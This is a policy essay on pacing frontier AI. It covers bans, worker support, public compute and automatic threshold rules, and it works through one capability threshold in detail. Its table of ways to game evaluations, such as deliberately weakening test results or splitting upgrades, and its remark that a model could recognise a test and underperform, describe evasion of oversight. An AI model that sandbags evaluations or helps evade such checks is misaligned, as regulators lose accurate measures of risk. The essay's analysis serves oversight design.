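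American officials may not yet have the authority to do any of this. The AI Futures Project thinks the federal government could already require companies to pace development with little preparation. A reader of its blog replied that no law allows this and that new legislation would be too slow for these timelines. Making companies wait would require a statute, an agency that understands the models, and inspectors inside a handful of companies. In a September call for faster action, New York legislators urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that third parties can verify, in addition to government action (New York State Assembly, 2026). Labs that agree to slow down together might need an exemption from competition law.

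### Bans

The EU could ban incandescent bulbs because everyone knew what they were and better lamps were on sale, but superintelligence does not exist yet. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw it along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill reaches too far. A narrower list of traits would spare current products but might fail to cover a dangerous system.

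Bans on particular uses are easier and can start quickly. The EU's prohibitions on practices such as social scoring applied six months after the AI Act entered into force. Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which only a few companies could attempt. Amodei explains that the line is hard to draw because AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and full self-improvement lies at the far end of the same range. Unlike lamp makers, the companies would have no substitute to switch to, so they would have a strong reason to fight the ban or stretch its definitions.

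### Help for people who lose work

Governments can help people without predicting which jobs AI will replace, if payments depend on losing a job or income for any reason. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a wider safety net among Anthropic's proposals. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Congress created a small version in 2002 for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and let the wider programme it belonged to lapse in 2022.

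None of these proposals has become a national programme for people who lose work to AI. Limburg's miners had a state employer that could move many of them into gas and chemicals, but translators and junior programmers have no such employer. At Limburg's cost of about €155,000 for each lost job, helping a million people would cost about €155 billion. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests taxing the use of AI above a certain capability, because heavier use would tend to displace more people. Such a tax would slow displacement and could pay for help, but it would also make useful services more expensive, including for the people it is meant to protect.

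Governments can start payments through existing systems in weeks. Retraining programmes take longer, and their planners have to guess which jobs will still exist, so on a short timetable governments should get the payments working first.

### Publicly owned computing

California's SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California for start-ups and researchers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A consortium must first design the cluster and report by January 2027, more than a year after the law passed. German councils could build waterworks at their own pace because the design changed little, but a computing cluster bought after years of planning may already be outdated. A state also can't easily match what a frontier developer spends on computing.

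A public cluster can be useful without competing at the frontier, because independent testers need chips to examine models, and so do researchers whose questions have no commercial value. Fornabaio, Saloum and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability Transitions*, propose a shared international laboratory for testing frontier systems. Such a laboratory would need a budget to replace its chips every few years and a legal right to see companies' models.

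### Rules agreed in advance

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politicians with Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. One answer to this slowness is for lawmakers to agree in advance on a measurement, a threshold, and a response that follows automatically when the threshold is reached. For example, the Dutch deposit on small plastic bottles was set to take effect unless the industry cut bottle litter by more than 70%.

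If AI's efficiency at choosing experiments kept doubling every three months, it would double 16 times, or increase about 65,000-fold, while lawmakers spent four years on a new law. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but efficiency would double only once before a response that started within 90 days.

Threshold rules mostly move the delay to a time when it does less harm. Lawmakers still have to pass the rule before the danger is obvious, when support for it is weakest. But it may be easier to agree on than an immediate limit, because people who disagree about AI's speed can accept the same rule. Someone who expects slow progress should expect the limit to apply rarely and impose little burden. This expectation holds only if the rule measures something that tracks the danger, and a fixed amount of computing power stops doing so as chips get cheaper.

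An early rule can also lapse before anyone needs it, as Leiden's ban on drains into the canals did decades before the town's sewers fouled the water.

Policymakers would also have to build most of the system for measuring and assessing AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation and found that it specified the override of state laws in far more detail than how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models.

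### One threshold worked through

If Congress adopted the waiting period, it would have to define "significantly greater capabilities". It could, for example, use how efficiently a model chooses experiments, as measured by Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal. A wait could start whenever a new model was at least twice as efficient as the last model to complete one. At the recent pace of improvement, this would happen about every three months.

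The evaluator would run the test many times on secret tasks, because single results vary by chance. A government agency would assign the evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient one. The Illinois rules on fees and financial ties would also suit this arrangement.

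The company could not use the new model in its research until the result arrived. A result below the threshold would let the company use the model at once. A result above it would start a 90-day wait, during which testers would look for deception, sabotage and security flaws. The wait would end automatically unless the agency extended it and gave written reasons, and the company could challenge an extension in court. If each wait lasted as long as the gap between models, the company's researchers would always work with a model about half as efficient as its newest.

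Companies would want a low score, so most of the tricks involve making a model look weak or using it indirectly.

| Way to game the rule | Possible counter |
|---|---|
| Test the model with poor tools or train it to do badly | Let evaluators set up the test, and compare the score with the model's work inside the company |
| Make many small upgrades, each below the threshold | Compare each model with the last one to complete a wait |
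| Have the new model write training material for an older one, then use the older one | Count this as use of the new model, and retest the older one |
| Describe research as product engineering | Give embedded evaluators the usage records |
| Move the research to a foreign subsidiary | Cover all affiliates of any company that sells in the country |
| Put off declaring that training is finished | Test at fixed points during training |

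Even an honestly run test could mislead. TasteVal's few small tasks may miss skills that matter in very large training runs, and a model could recognise the test and underperform without being told to. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls about blocking models while the science of risk assessment is so young, but he still wants governments to have the power to block them. Compliance with a cap on research computing would be easier to measure, but the cap would also restrain safety research unless the law exempted it. An exemption would give companies a reason to call their other work safety research.

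### Objections to acting early

Early rules can lock in mistakes. Britain set a speed limit in 1865 in response to steam traction engines, and it still held back light motor cars in the 1890s. Lawmakers can reduce this risk with limits that expire or that officials can adjust. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by expanding it and by waiting, and finds that an adaptive cap on its growth rate gives the best guarantee against the worst case. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also favours adjustable brakes, because nobody knows in advance when the critical period will come and a fixed pause could come too early. Lobbyists can push for changes to an adjustable limit, so the law should specify what evidence justifies a change. The House draft's three-year override of state laws would itself lock in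 a choice for a long time by AI's standards.

National rules may also push development abroad. Rules on sales reduce this problem, since New York's law applies to any model deployed in the state, wherever the company trains it. Norway similarly used its position as a car buyer to influence foreign carmakers. But a developer could use a model privately in another country without selling it, and a rival government could ignore the rules. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants an early pause and a serious attempt at an international deal. A wait of a few months might fit within the American lead, but a slowdown of many years would need China's agreement. Fornabaio and colleagues would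 build a shared scientific baseline before considering temporary international limits on high-risk research, which could take so long that the limits would come too late to be useful.

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If a cure for something that kills a million people a year arrived two months late, about 170,000 more people would die. Supporters of pacing should count those deaths. There would be fewer of them if trials, factories and hospitals limit how fast cures reach patients, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests, because a slightly later discovery might then reach patients at about the same time. Doctors and scientists could also keep using current models during the wait. A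 serious accident could delay AI for longer than pacing would, much as Fukushima helped end nuclear power in Germany. How these losses compare depends on the chance of such an accident, which nobody can yet measure well.

Fast action can also bypass debate, as it did in France in 1974. Georgetown Law (2025) has published a proposal to streamline rulemaking for technology regulators, which would shorten the period in which outsiders can object. Thresholds allow more debate, since legislators can argue in public about the measure and the response before action is urgent. Emergency powers will still be necessary for dangers that no threshold covers. An emergency order could lapse after 90 days unless the legislature voted to keep it, which would give opponents a set date to make their case.
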